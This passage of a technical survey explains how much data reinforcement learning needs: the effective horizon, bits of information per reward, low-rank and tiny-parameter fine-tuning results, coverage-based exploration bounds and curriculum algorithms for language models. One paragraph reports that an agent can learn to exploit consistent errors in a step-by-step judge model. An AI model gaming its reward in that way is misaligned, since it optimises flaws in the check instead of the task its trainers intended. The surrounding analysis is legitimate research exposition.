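Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small grid worlds. The largest tasks have tens of millions of states. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some to keep the tables manageable. From a complete table, they could calculate the exact value of every action under any policy.

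In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the highest average return if every later action were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million interactions in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Random play can guide the agent because a good move usually improves its prospects even if it plays badly afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called GORP:

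1. At the first step, try every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends, and repeat this m times.
2. Find the sequence with the highest average return and fix its first action.
3. Move to the next step and do the same, until every action in the episode is fixed.

With A actions and H steps, this takes H × A^k × m episodes of H steps each, or H²A^k·m interactions. The effective horizon combines k and m into a single exponent:

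$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right),\qquad \text{interactions}=H^2A^{H_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

Here m_k is the smallest number of random continuations GORP needs to find the best policy at least half the time. This quantity is unrelated to the 1/(1 − γ) of discounted tasks, which has the same name.

Suppose an agent has four actions, and random play reaches the goal 2% of the time after the right action and 1% of the time after a wrong one. Telling the right action from a wrong one with 95% confidence takes about 800 random episodes per action. If 800 were enough at every step, the effective horizon would be at most 1 + log₄ 800, or about 5.8. With 100 steps per episode, GORP would then use 32 million interactions. The worst case for a deterministic task, H·A^H/2, is about 10⁶² interactions.

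On a lock that gives a reward for only one sequence of actions, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, so GORP does no better than guessing. If every correct action gives its own reward, the effective horizon is short. It stays short even if the agent receives all those rewards together at the end, because a correct first action still raises the average return of the random play that follows.

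In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million interactions, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### How well the effective horizon predicts success

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with PPO's measured results on all 155 tasks. One bound uses the covering length, which is the number of random episodes needed to try every action in every state. Another uses the planning window, which is the number of steps ahead the agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The bound for optimistic exploration multiplies the number of states by the number of actions and the horizon.

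| Predictor of PPO's results | Rank correlation with interactions needed | Typical error in interactions | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 70 billion times | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6 million times | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |
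| DQN's measured results | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

The first two numeric columns cover only the tasks that PPO solved. PPO solved 61% of the tasks, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. The worst-case bound barely improves on that, while the effective horizon predicts success about as well as running a different algorithm on the same task. The 86% is somewhat inflated because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best threshold for each predictor using the same tasks it was predicting. The bound for optimistic exploration comes slightly closer to the number of interactions, but it does little to show which tasks are harder.

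The effective horizon is less accurate at predicting how changing the rewards affects learning speed. Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, making 77 new versions. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70).

The measure is hard to use mainly because calculating it exactly requires the complete table of states, and anyone who has that table can solve the task by ordinary planning, without any learning. The measure also leaves out generalisation between similar states.

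Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added chance and neural networks to study generalisation. At every step, each of the 155 tasks had a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, choosing actions by their value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, trains a network to predict the returns, and then looks a few steps ahead. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both of them solved, and it never succeeded where both failed. SQIRL's network only has to predict accurately on data like its training data, which networks generally do well. This could explain why networks succeed even when measures such as the Bellman eluder dimension give no useful guarantee.

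An agent may still need to account for distant rewards when the effective horizon is short. GORP looks only a few steps ahead when it compares actions, but it runs each of its random episodes to the end. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows that cutting logged episodes into short pieces can destroy information that the agent cannot recover. For example, a piece that ends at step 20 omits a reward at step 100.

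Combining several small actions into one larger action also shortens the horizon. A summary on the website labindex, *horizon length*, describes a 2026 study of language-model agents on tasks such as Sudoku and online shopping. Training became unstable as the number of actions grew, and combining actions made it stable again. Agents trained on shorter versions of the tasks could also handle longer ones.

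### Properties to check before estimating

The theory can't reliably predict how many episodes an agent will need to learn a new game from a description of the game, but it shows which properties of the task to examine.

- How often does random play earn a reward? If 10,000 random episodes earn none, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. For an agent that starts from a pretrained policy, the relevant episodes are those of that policy.
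- Does one good action improve the average return of the random play that follows? The smaller the improvement, the more episodes the agent needs to detect it.
- How many correct actions in a row does it take before the average return improves? With A actions to choose from, each extra one multiplies the cost of an exhaustive search by A.
- Can the agent restart from any state? Without restarts, it may have to survive many risky steps to gather evidence about the last one.
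- How much do transitions and rewards depend on chance? In a deterministic task, one trial can settle a question that otherwise needs hundreds.
- Do the agent's inputs contain everything it needs to predict returns, for mediocre policies as well as the best one? The agent has to learn from its early, mediocre play. For a neural network, the best available evidence is how similar networks have performed on similar tasks.

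## How much information a reward carries

A reward that only indicates success or failure at the end of an episode carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode was. This limits how much an agent can learn from its rewards. The limit can be calculated without counting the task's states, so it also applies to language models.

### Bits per token

The unit of information is the bit. An event with probability p carries −log₂p bits, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and drawing one particular card from 1,024 carries 10. Entropy is the average information over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

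The philosopher Toby Ord uses bits to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the right one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the right token carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it can also use the context. It stays at about 3 bits for most of training.

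A reinforcement-learning episode of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit of information if the reward is only success or failure. Ord chose that length because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. Agents that use tools have longer episodes. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that the model generated about a million of these.

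| | Bits per token | Compared with late pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 3 | |
| Episode of 10,000 tokens | at most 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
| Episode of 1,000,000 tokens | at most 0.000001 | 3 million times less |

Ord assumes that generating a token and learning from it takes about as much computation as learning from a token in pretraining, so the same ratios apply to information per unit of computation.

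He checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers) and 10¹³ tokens of training text. The parameters occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, or 3 bits per token. But a network can't fill all its storage with knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have retained only 0.2 bits per token. The gap would then still be a factor of 2,000 for the shorter episodes and 200,000 for the longer ones.

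### How the pass rate changes the count

A reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the agent's pass rate is p, the average information per episode is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
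| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| One in a million | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

A rare success carries a lot of information, but it happens too seldom to make up for all the failures that carry almost none. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode. Ord points out that this is a problem for anyone who needs very high reliability, because the agent has to keep training on tasks it can already do.

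Many training methods for language models make several attempts at each question and use the average reward as the baseline. If all the attempts get the same reward, the policy doesn't change. DeepSeek made 16 attempts per question when it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. At a pass rate of 50%, nearly every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. At 1%, 15% of groups do, and at one in a million, about one group in 60,000 does.

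When an agent is usually wrong, seeing the right answer gives it far more information than a reward that only marks its guess as right or wrong. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing the word in a text provides 16.6 bits, while a reward for the model's guess provides 0.00018 bits on average. The difference shrinks when there are fewer possible answers. With four equally likely answers, seeing the right one provides 2 bits and the reward provides 0.81 on average. With two, both provide 1 bit, because ruling out one answer reveals the other.

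A reward carries more than a tenth of a bit only when the pass rate is between about 1.3% and 98.7%, so an agent that starts with a very low pass rate may spend most of its training getting almost no information. If every tenfold increase in pass rate took equally long, an agent that started at 1 in 100,000 and trained until it reached 50% would spend two thirds of that time below 1.3%. That assumption is doubtful because it comes from scaling laws that describe how a model's error falls in pretraining, and pass rates in reinforcement learning may behave differently.

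### Keeping the pass rate near one half

In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself. The two are equally strong, so each wins about half the games if there are no draws, and each result carries about 1 bit of information. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the win rate stays near one half throughout training.

The result of a win-or-loss game between equally rated players carries one bit of information. Against an opponent rated 400 Elo points higher, a player wins about 9% of games, so the result carries 0.44 bits. With a gap of 800 points it carries 0.08 bits, and with a gap of 1,200 points it carries 0.011. A beginner would need almost 90 games against an opponent 1,200 points stronger to get as much information from the results as from one game against an equal.

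An agent trained by self-play learns to beat the current copy of itself, but the same strategy may not beat other opponents. Some game-playing agents learn from more than the results of games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also learned to imitate the moves that a search through possible continuations rated highly, which gave it information at every move.

When a task has no opponent, trainers need to supply problems of the right difficulty. Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 problems every time, fails 600 every time, and solves the remaining 100 half the time. An episode on a random problem provides 0.1 bits on average, while one on the last 100 provides 1 bit. Trainers get ten times as much information per episode by using only those 100, until the model improves and they have to find harder ones. They don't need to measure difficulty precisely, because any pass rate between 30% and 70% gives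 at least 0.88 bits. Sixteen attempts at a problem with a 50% pass rate typically give an estimate within 12.5 percentage points of the true rate.

Training on easier problems helps only if it teaches the skill that harder ones require. Short tasks avoid long episodes, but Ord points out that their rewards carry less information if the model is already good at the tasks.

### From bits to a minimum number of episodes

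Suppose that one of M policies is the right one, that all are equally likely at first, and that the agent learns about them only from rewards. After N episodes with rewards of 1 or 0, there are at most 2ᴺ possible sequences of rewards. The agent can't distinguish more policies than there are sequences, so it needs at least log₂M episodes to be sure of finding the right one. When the pass rate is far from one half, most of those sequences are very unlikely, and the minimum rises to

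$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log_2 M}{\text{average bits per episode}}$$

The count of policies should leave out differences that don't matter. In the six-by-six maze, a table with one of four moves for each of the 36 squares has 4³⁶ possible versions, which take 72 bits to tell apart. If the agent never slips off one known route of ten squares, it needs only the right moves on those squares, which take 20 bits to specify. Some policies may also be more likely than others at the start. If a base model already gives the right approach a probability of one in a thousand, only about 10 bits are missing, which is one way to see why pretraining matters so much.

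The combination lock with 20 positions has 2²⁰ possible combinations, so identifying the right one requires 20 bits of information. The first attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success and provides 0.00002 bits on average. At that rate, collecting 20 bits takes about 980,000 attempts, close to the million that random guessing needs on average. An agent that never repeats a combination needs about half as many, because each failure slightly raises the next attempt's chance of success.

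The formula can also greatly overestimate how much an agent learns, since a reward may depend mostly on luck. If a coin toss decides every reward, each one carries 1 bit but teaches the agent nothing. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) therefore measures a task's difficulty by the mutual information between the policy's parameters and the return, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

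For the two levers that give a reward 50% and 55% of the time, the result of a pull provides at most 0.0018 bits about which lever is better, because most of its randomness is luck. Being right 95% of the time takes 0.71 bits, and therefore at least 390 pulls. Comparing the averages takes about 1,080 pulls in total. The formula suggests that one pull could be enough, because finding the better lever takes 1 bit and the result of a pull has an entropy of almost 1 bit.

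### Information outside the reward

The directed explorer, which observes the choice that ended each attempt, opens the same lock in 11 attempts on average. Each attempt reveals the right choice at about two positions on average, or about 2 bits, while the reward alone provides almost no information. The minimum from the previous section doesn't apply to this agent because it learns from observations as well as rewards.

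Observations often carry much more information than the reward. When a programming agent runs its code, a 500-token error message may carry hundreds of bits. The agent can use the message to fix the program during the same episode, but policy-gradient training preserves very little of that information for later episodes.

Thinking Machines explain why. The update from one episode is a direction, S, multiplied by the advantage, which is the return minus the baseline. When a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, its current policy determines what it writes, so the direction contains no new information about which responses earn a reward. All of that information has to come through the advantage. If G is the update, R the unknown reward function, and B the number of values the advantage can take, then, given the training history,

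$$I(G;R)\;\le\;I(\text{Adv};R\mid S)\;\le\;H(\text{Adv})\;\le\;\log_2 B$$

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The limit is the same for a small network and a very large one.

When the agent uses tools, the direction of the update also depends on what the tools return, such as an error message. But the update only makes an action more or less likely in the situation where the agent took it, and doesn't train the network to predict the error message. Thinking Machines say that the limit of about 1 bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients, because an agent that learns a model of its environment by predicting its observations could extract much more information from each episode.

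### How little the model has to change

If rewards provide so little information, a model should be able to store everything it learns from them in very few parameters. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, determines the number of trainable parameters. At rank 1, the addition to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion.

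The researchers trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards provide at most 320,000 bits, so 3 million parameters should be ample. Rank-1 LoRA did reach the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, both on these problems and on easier ones for schoolchildren. The researchers got similar results with another model, Qwen3-8B, on a larger and harder set of problems. When they instead trained models to imitate example responses, the low-rank additions ran out of capacity and learning slowed. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, now for this reason recommends lower ranks for reinforcement learning.

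These results are consistent with the limit of 1 bit per episode but don't prove it, because a small addition would also be enough if the rewards carried more information and the model needed little of it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used far smaller additions in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. That makes 90,000 episodes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits.

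| Parameters trained | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. To raise its accuracy by 15 percentage points, the model therefore needed to store at most about 1/400 of the information the rewards could have carried.

The starting accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that measured 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same test. They report 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points. Averaged over six mathematics tests, however, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

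Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, so the result may not apply to tasks that require new knowledge.

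### Why a few bits can be enough

A worked solution of 1,000 tokens may carry about 1,000 bits, but most of them concern wording, layout and the order of routine steps. If the solution succeeds because it uses one method out of four, only 2 bits matter. A model that imitates the solution has to learn from all the bits, because nothing marks the ones that matter.

Rewards help distinguish the choices that matter from those that don't. Over many attempts, the right method is associated with high rewards, while "thus" and "so" each appear about as often in successes as in failures. The updates for the method therefore add up, while those for the wording tend to cancel out. Morris and colleagues call this signal separation and hypothesize that it explains why reinforcement learning works with so few parameters.

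The same idea might explain why reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model within tens or hundreds of updates, even though pretraining provides far more bits. The information from pretraining covers everything people write about. Only a small part concerns any one task, and the rest may obscure that part in the updates. This account is speculative because it depends on how much of the information in pretraining is relevant to a given task, which is hard to measure.

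If the account is right, it also explains why reinforcement learning needs a strong base model: the few bits it provides are enough only if the model has already learned most of what it needs. By Ord's count, pretraining on GPT-4's training text provides up to 3 × 10¹³ bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about one for every six million from pretraining. A model that had to learn language from success or failure alone would need trillions of episodes.

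### Rewards for partial success

Trainers can also raise the number of bits per episode. Suppose an automatic check runs ten tests on a program, and the program passes each one independently half the time. A reward for passing all ten carries about 0.01 bits. The number of tests passed carries 2.7 bits, and the ten separate results carry 10 bits. In practice the results usually depend on each other, since a program that doesn't run fails every test, so the real gain is smaller. Ord notes that a 32-bit number used as a reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

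An agent can also be rewarded at each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which reveals only the total reward of an episode, from process supervision, which reveals the reward at every step. Process supervision can locate the step where a solution went wrong. It can also catch a mistake in a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

How much step-by-step rewards help depends on the task as well as the number of bits they carry. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that learning from outcomes needs almost as few episodes as learning from step-by-step rewards if the task has bounded coverability. Bounded coverability means, roughly, that one fixed mixture of situations represents those that any policy could reach. But the paper also describes a task with d features where an agent needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes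 with rewards at every step, and exponentially many with only the final reward.

For a language model, the rewards for individual steps usually come from another model trained to judge reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased and that the agent can learn to exploit their errors, while checking the final answer gives a sparse but reliable reward. Random errors only reduce the information. A judge that is wrong at random 10% of the time still provides 0.53 bits about a step that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Consistent errors are worse because the agent gets better at exploiting them with more episodes.

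### From a ceiling to a speed

The number of bits per episode is an upper limit on the information a model can get from rewards. Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less than this limit allows, and that some information is far more valuable than other information. He writes that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not. A method whose limit is a million times higher than another's therefore won't necessarily improve a model a million times faster.

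To convert the ceiling into a learning speed, one would need to know how much performance improves with each bit. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that in a mathematical problem called the insatiable linear bandit, each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about the unknown parameter. For a language model, the corresponding number depends on the task and what the model already knows.

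Even a very low information rate doesn't imply that progress will slow down. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same gain, each tenfold increase in computation could bring the same improvement as the last. Progress per tenfold increase falls only if the information rate falls during training, for example because episodes get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, a hundred times as much computation produces only ten times as many episodes. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord) gives a pessimistic estimate of this progress, based on measured results rather than the count of bits.

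Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite the low limit on how much information a reward carries because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches thousands of subjects at once. He expects fewer surprising new abilities as companies shift computation to reinforcement learning. This prediction is consistent with the limit but doesn't follow from it, because a general habit such as checking one's own answers might take very few bits to learn.

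The ceiling is most useful in estimates for tasks that require a lot of arbitrary information. Suppose an agent has to memorise 1,000 product codes, each with 1,024 equally likely possibilities. In each episode it gives one code and learns only whether that code is right. The codes contain 10,000 bits and each result carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 10,000 episodes, or at least 21,000 if its pass rate averages 10%. A plan to do it in 5,000 episodes would need another source of information, such as a list of the codes.

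## How a pretrained model changes the cost of learning

How long a language model has to search for its first reward depends mostly on how often its base model already succeeds.

### The wait for a first success

If the base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With p = 10⁻⁴ and 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10,000 attempts and 200 million tokens. Half the time, the first success comes within about 6,900 attempts, but one time in twenty it takes more than about 30,000.

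The model needs far fewer tokens if the task splits into two halves that a program can check separately. Suppose the model completes each half with probability 10⁻². It needs about 100 attempts to pass the first half, and can then start from that success and make about 100 attempts at the second. If each attempt at a half takes 10,000 tokens, the total is 2 million tokens, a hundredth of the original total. Without the intermediate check, both halves have to succeed in the same attempt, which happens only once in 10,000 attempts.

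But the check has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the failed attempts at the first half, about half of the attempts it accepts are failures, so the model often continues from a wrong first half.

Learning speeds up after the first success. In the maze, a policy with a single adjustable number θ turned right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Suppose the policy at first turns right, and so succeeds, only once in 10,000 episodes. With a learning rate of 1, one success raises θ by about 1 and makes the next success about 2.7 times as likely. The second success then takes about 3,700 more episodes and the third about 1,400. Learning to turn right reliably takes roughly 16,000 episodes, nearly two thirds of them spent waiting for the first success. A real model trains on many problems at once, so success on easier problems may raise p on a hard one before the model has solved it.

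An average pass rate can hide how many attempts the hardest problems take. If a model solves half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half once in a million attempts, its average pass rate is about 5%. At that rate, a problem would take 20 attempts to solve on average, but each hard problem takes about a million.

### Coverage

A general version of the 1/p rule comes from Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their learner receives a prompt x, generates a response y and gets a reward r between 0 and R_max. It tries to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model:

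$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the base model, the last factor is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective, π*, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, over all prompts and responses:

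$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A large coefficient means the base model gives little probability to a response that the best policy favours. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses the base model must generate before one gets a high reward by chance.

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model gives the rewarded response a probability of 10⁻⁴. With β = 0.05, the best policy chooses that response more than 99.99% of the time, so the coefficient is about 10,000, the same as 1/p. With β = 0.2, the stronger penalty means the best policy chooses it only 1.5% of the time, and the coefficient falls to 146. The coefficient is smaller because the best policy now improves much less on the base model, not because the problem is easier.

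### Passive and active exploration

Most training methods for language models explore passively: they sample responses from the current policy and do nothing in particular to seek out unusual ones. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier result for one such method, online DPO, which generates two responses to each prompt and adjusts the policy to fit the difference in their rewards. Up to a constant, the number of rewards it needs is at least

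$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

The second term is a cap, because no response's probability can grow by a larger factor than that.

An active explorer chooses responses for what it can learn from their rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, each reward also helps predict the rewards of responses the model hasn't tried. The XPO algorithm uses this structure by adding an exploration bonus to the training objective. It needs about d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the best policy, regardless of coverage. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 rewards. Ignoring constants, this is no improvement on passive exploration if the coverage coefficient is 10,000, but it is 2,500 times fewer rewards if the coefficient is 100 million.

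Predicting that a response would earn a high reward is not enough, though, because the model still has to generate it. Foster and colleagues therefore count generated responses separately from rewards. They prove that, for rewards of at most 1, any algorithm that gets by with rewards for fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must, in the worst case, generate a number of responses on the order of

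$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_{\mathrm{cov}}\right\}$$

In the proof, the learner must find one good response among many poor ones. A policy can generate that response much more often than the base model does only if its weights already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can try directions one at a time, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of features. Its alternative is to sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about C_cov attempts.

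This bound describes how the number of responses required grows, but it gives little information about small cases. With β = 0.05 and 20 features, the first term is 1.03, so the theorem requires only about one response. With 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000, and the coverage coefficient sets the minimum whenever it is lower than that.

Which count matters more depends on the source of the reward. If people grade the responses or a slow program checks proofs, rewards are scarce and active exploration can help a great deal. If a unit test takes a second but each response takes 20,000 tokens to generate, generation is the main limit, and the theorem gives no way to avoid the dependence on coverage.

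### An algorithm that asks for few rewards

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and whose computation grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. It works as follows:

1. The base model generates many pairs of responses to each prompt. The algorithm asks for the rewards of a pair only if the two responses differ in a way that the pairs it has already stored don't cover. It then stores that pair too.
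2. It fits the weights of the features to all the rewards so far.
3. It generates more responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted reward. Where the stored pairs provide too little evidence, it ignores the prediction.
4. It gets the rewards of the accepted responses, fits the weights again and returns to step 3.

The stored set stops growing at a size that depends on the number of features, so the algorithm can look through a huge number of responses while asking for few rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

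$$T_{\mathrm{data}}\approx\frac{R_{\max}^2\,d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\mathrm{comp}}\approx C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\mathrm{data}}^2$$

where T_data counts rewards and T_comp counts generated responses. With 20 features, a maximum reward of 1, β = ε = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 10,000, the formulas give 160,000 rewards and about 10¹⁷ responses. No one could afford that many, so the result shows that polynomial computation is possible without offering a practical method. The finished policy is also expensive to use. It produces each answer by filtering responses from the base model, which can again take about C_cov attempts.

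XPO avoids this filtering by changing the training objective, but no one knows how to optimise that objective efficiently. Foster and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method that explores only by sampling from policies of the form below can combine few rewards with polynomial computation:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

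This is the linear softmax family, where φ is the features and θ is the weights. It resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Because the features stay fixed, the theory doesn't cover any improvement that comes from learning new ones. The algorithms depend on this assumption, and Foster and colleagues say that extending the work to nonlinear policies is perhaps the most important open question.

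They also show that if a learner can return to a partly finished response and try different continuations, the work needed to learn depends on coverage at each step instead of coverage of the whole response. If the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to take the right step at each of 30 points, the coverage coefficient is 2 per step but 2³⁰, about a billion, for the whole response. Splitting a task in half reduces the work in the same way, but by much less. The result requires that the best policy can be written as a linear softmax at every step, which doesn't follow from the same assumption about whole responses.

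### Letting the model choose its practice problems

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many attempts a model that trains on many problems can save by concentrating on those it still gets wrong. The paper starts with a simple method that has no curriculum. For each problem, the base model generates enough attempts to find a correct one, which takes about C attempts if it gives the correct reasoning a probability of at least 1/C. The method then trains a new model on the attempts that pass the check. For the new model to answer all but a fraction ε of new problems correctly, the method needs about d/ε training problems, where d now measures the complexity of the family of models it chooses from. It therefore needs about dC/ε attempts in total.

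Their own algorithm, AutoTune.RL, trains a series of models:

1. It runs the models it has so far on new problems and uses the checker to find those that too many of them get wrong.
2. It selects about d problems, favouring these, and generates about C attempts at each with the base model.
3. It trains another model on the successful attempts, aiming for 75% accuracy on the selected problems.
4. It adds this model to the group. After the last round, the models answer new problems by vote.

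Each round corrects a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). The expensive search takes place on about d problems per round, while finding out which problems the models get wrong needs only one attempt per model and problem. Leaving out logarithms, the total falls to

$$dC+\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

With d = 100, C = 10,000 and an error of 1%, the simple method needs 100 million attempts and AutoTune.RL needs about a million. With an error of 10%, the simple method needs 10 million and AutoTune.RL still needs about a million. The curriculum greatly reduces the number of attempts needed for high accuracy, but the model still has to find its first successes, and with poor coverage that takes as many attempts as before.

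Some training systems already use rougher versions of this idea. DAPO drops any problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail. This saves computation but also discards hard problems that would have needed more attempts to produce a first success. AutoTune.RL is designed to keep trying those problems.

The proof assumes that every model gives one fixed response to each prompt, that some model in the family is always right, that each problem has a single correct answer, and that the checker never makes a mistake. The base model must also cover the correct reasoning on every problem. If it doesn't, the algorithm stops attempting the problems it can't solve. The base model never improves during the search, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy that generates the attempts gets better.

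### Building long solutions from short ones

A curriculum can help more when long problems are made up of shorter ones. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as keeping a running total through a long list of instructions. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the next instruction, so any stretch of the calculation is itself a complete problem.

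Suppose the base model gets a stretch of ten steps right once in ten attempts. To finish a 100-step task, it must get ten stretches right in a row, which happens about once in ten billion attempts. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the full task, the model would almost never receive a reward.

The AutoLearn.RL algorithm cuts the long problem into stretches of ten steps. The base model guesses the state at the end of each stretch, and the checker confirms or rejects the guess. The algorithm trains models on these short problems, again concentrating on the ones that earlier models got wrong, and then chains the short solutions together. Errors add up along the chain, so ten stretches with an error of 2.5% each can have a combined error of 25%. The models for the short problems therefore have to be much more accurate than the final model.

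Leaving out logarithms, the number of steps that the models generate during training is at most about

$$\frac{dT}{\varepsilon}+dT\,C_{\mathrm{ans}}+dB\,C_{\mathrm{seq}}$$

where T is the full length, B is the length of a stretch, and the two coefficients measure how well the base model covers the correct end state of a stretch and its complete reasoning. With d = 100, T = 100, B = 10, both coefficients at 10 and an error of 1%, this comes to about 1.1 million steps, or 11,000 attempts of full length. Searching for a single success on the full task would take about a million times as many.

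This saving depends on a checker that can judge the state after any number of steps. A programming task with tests for every function comes close to providing one, but a mathematics problem where only the final answer can be checked does not. The theory also assumes that nothing is random and that the next step depends only on the current state, whereas a language model can use the whole text so far.

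### When a final reward teaches the right steps

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks rewards only the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines when that reward is enough for a model to learn the correct intermediate steps. The model in the paper already has all the skills it needs and only has to learn which one to use at each step. It trains only on its successful attempts.

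Whether training makes a choice more likely depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model uses this skill at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it uses another skill at this step})}$$

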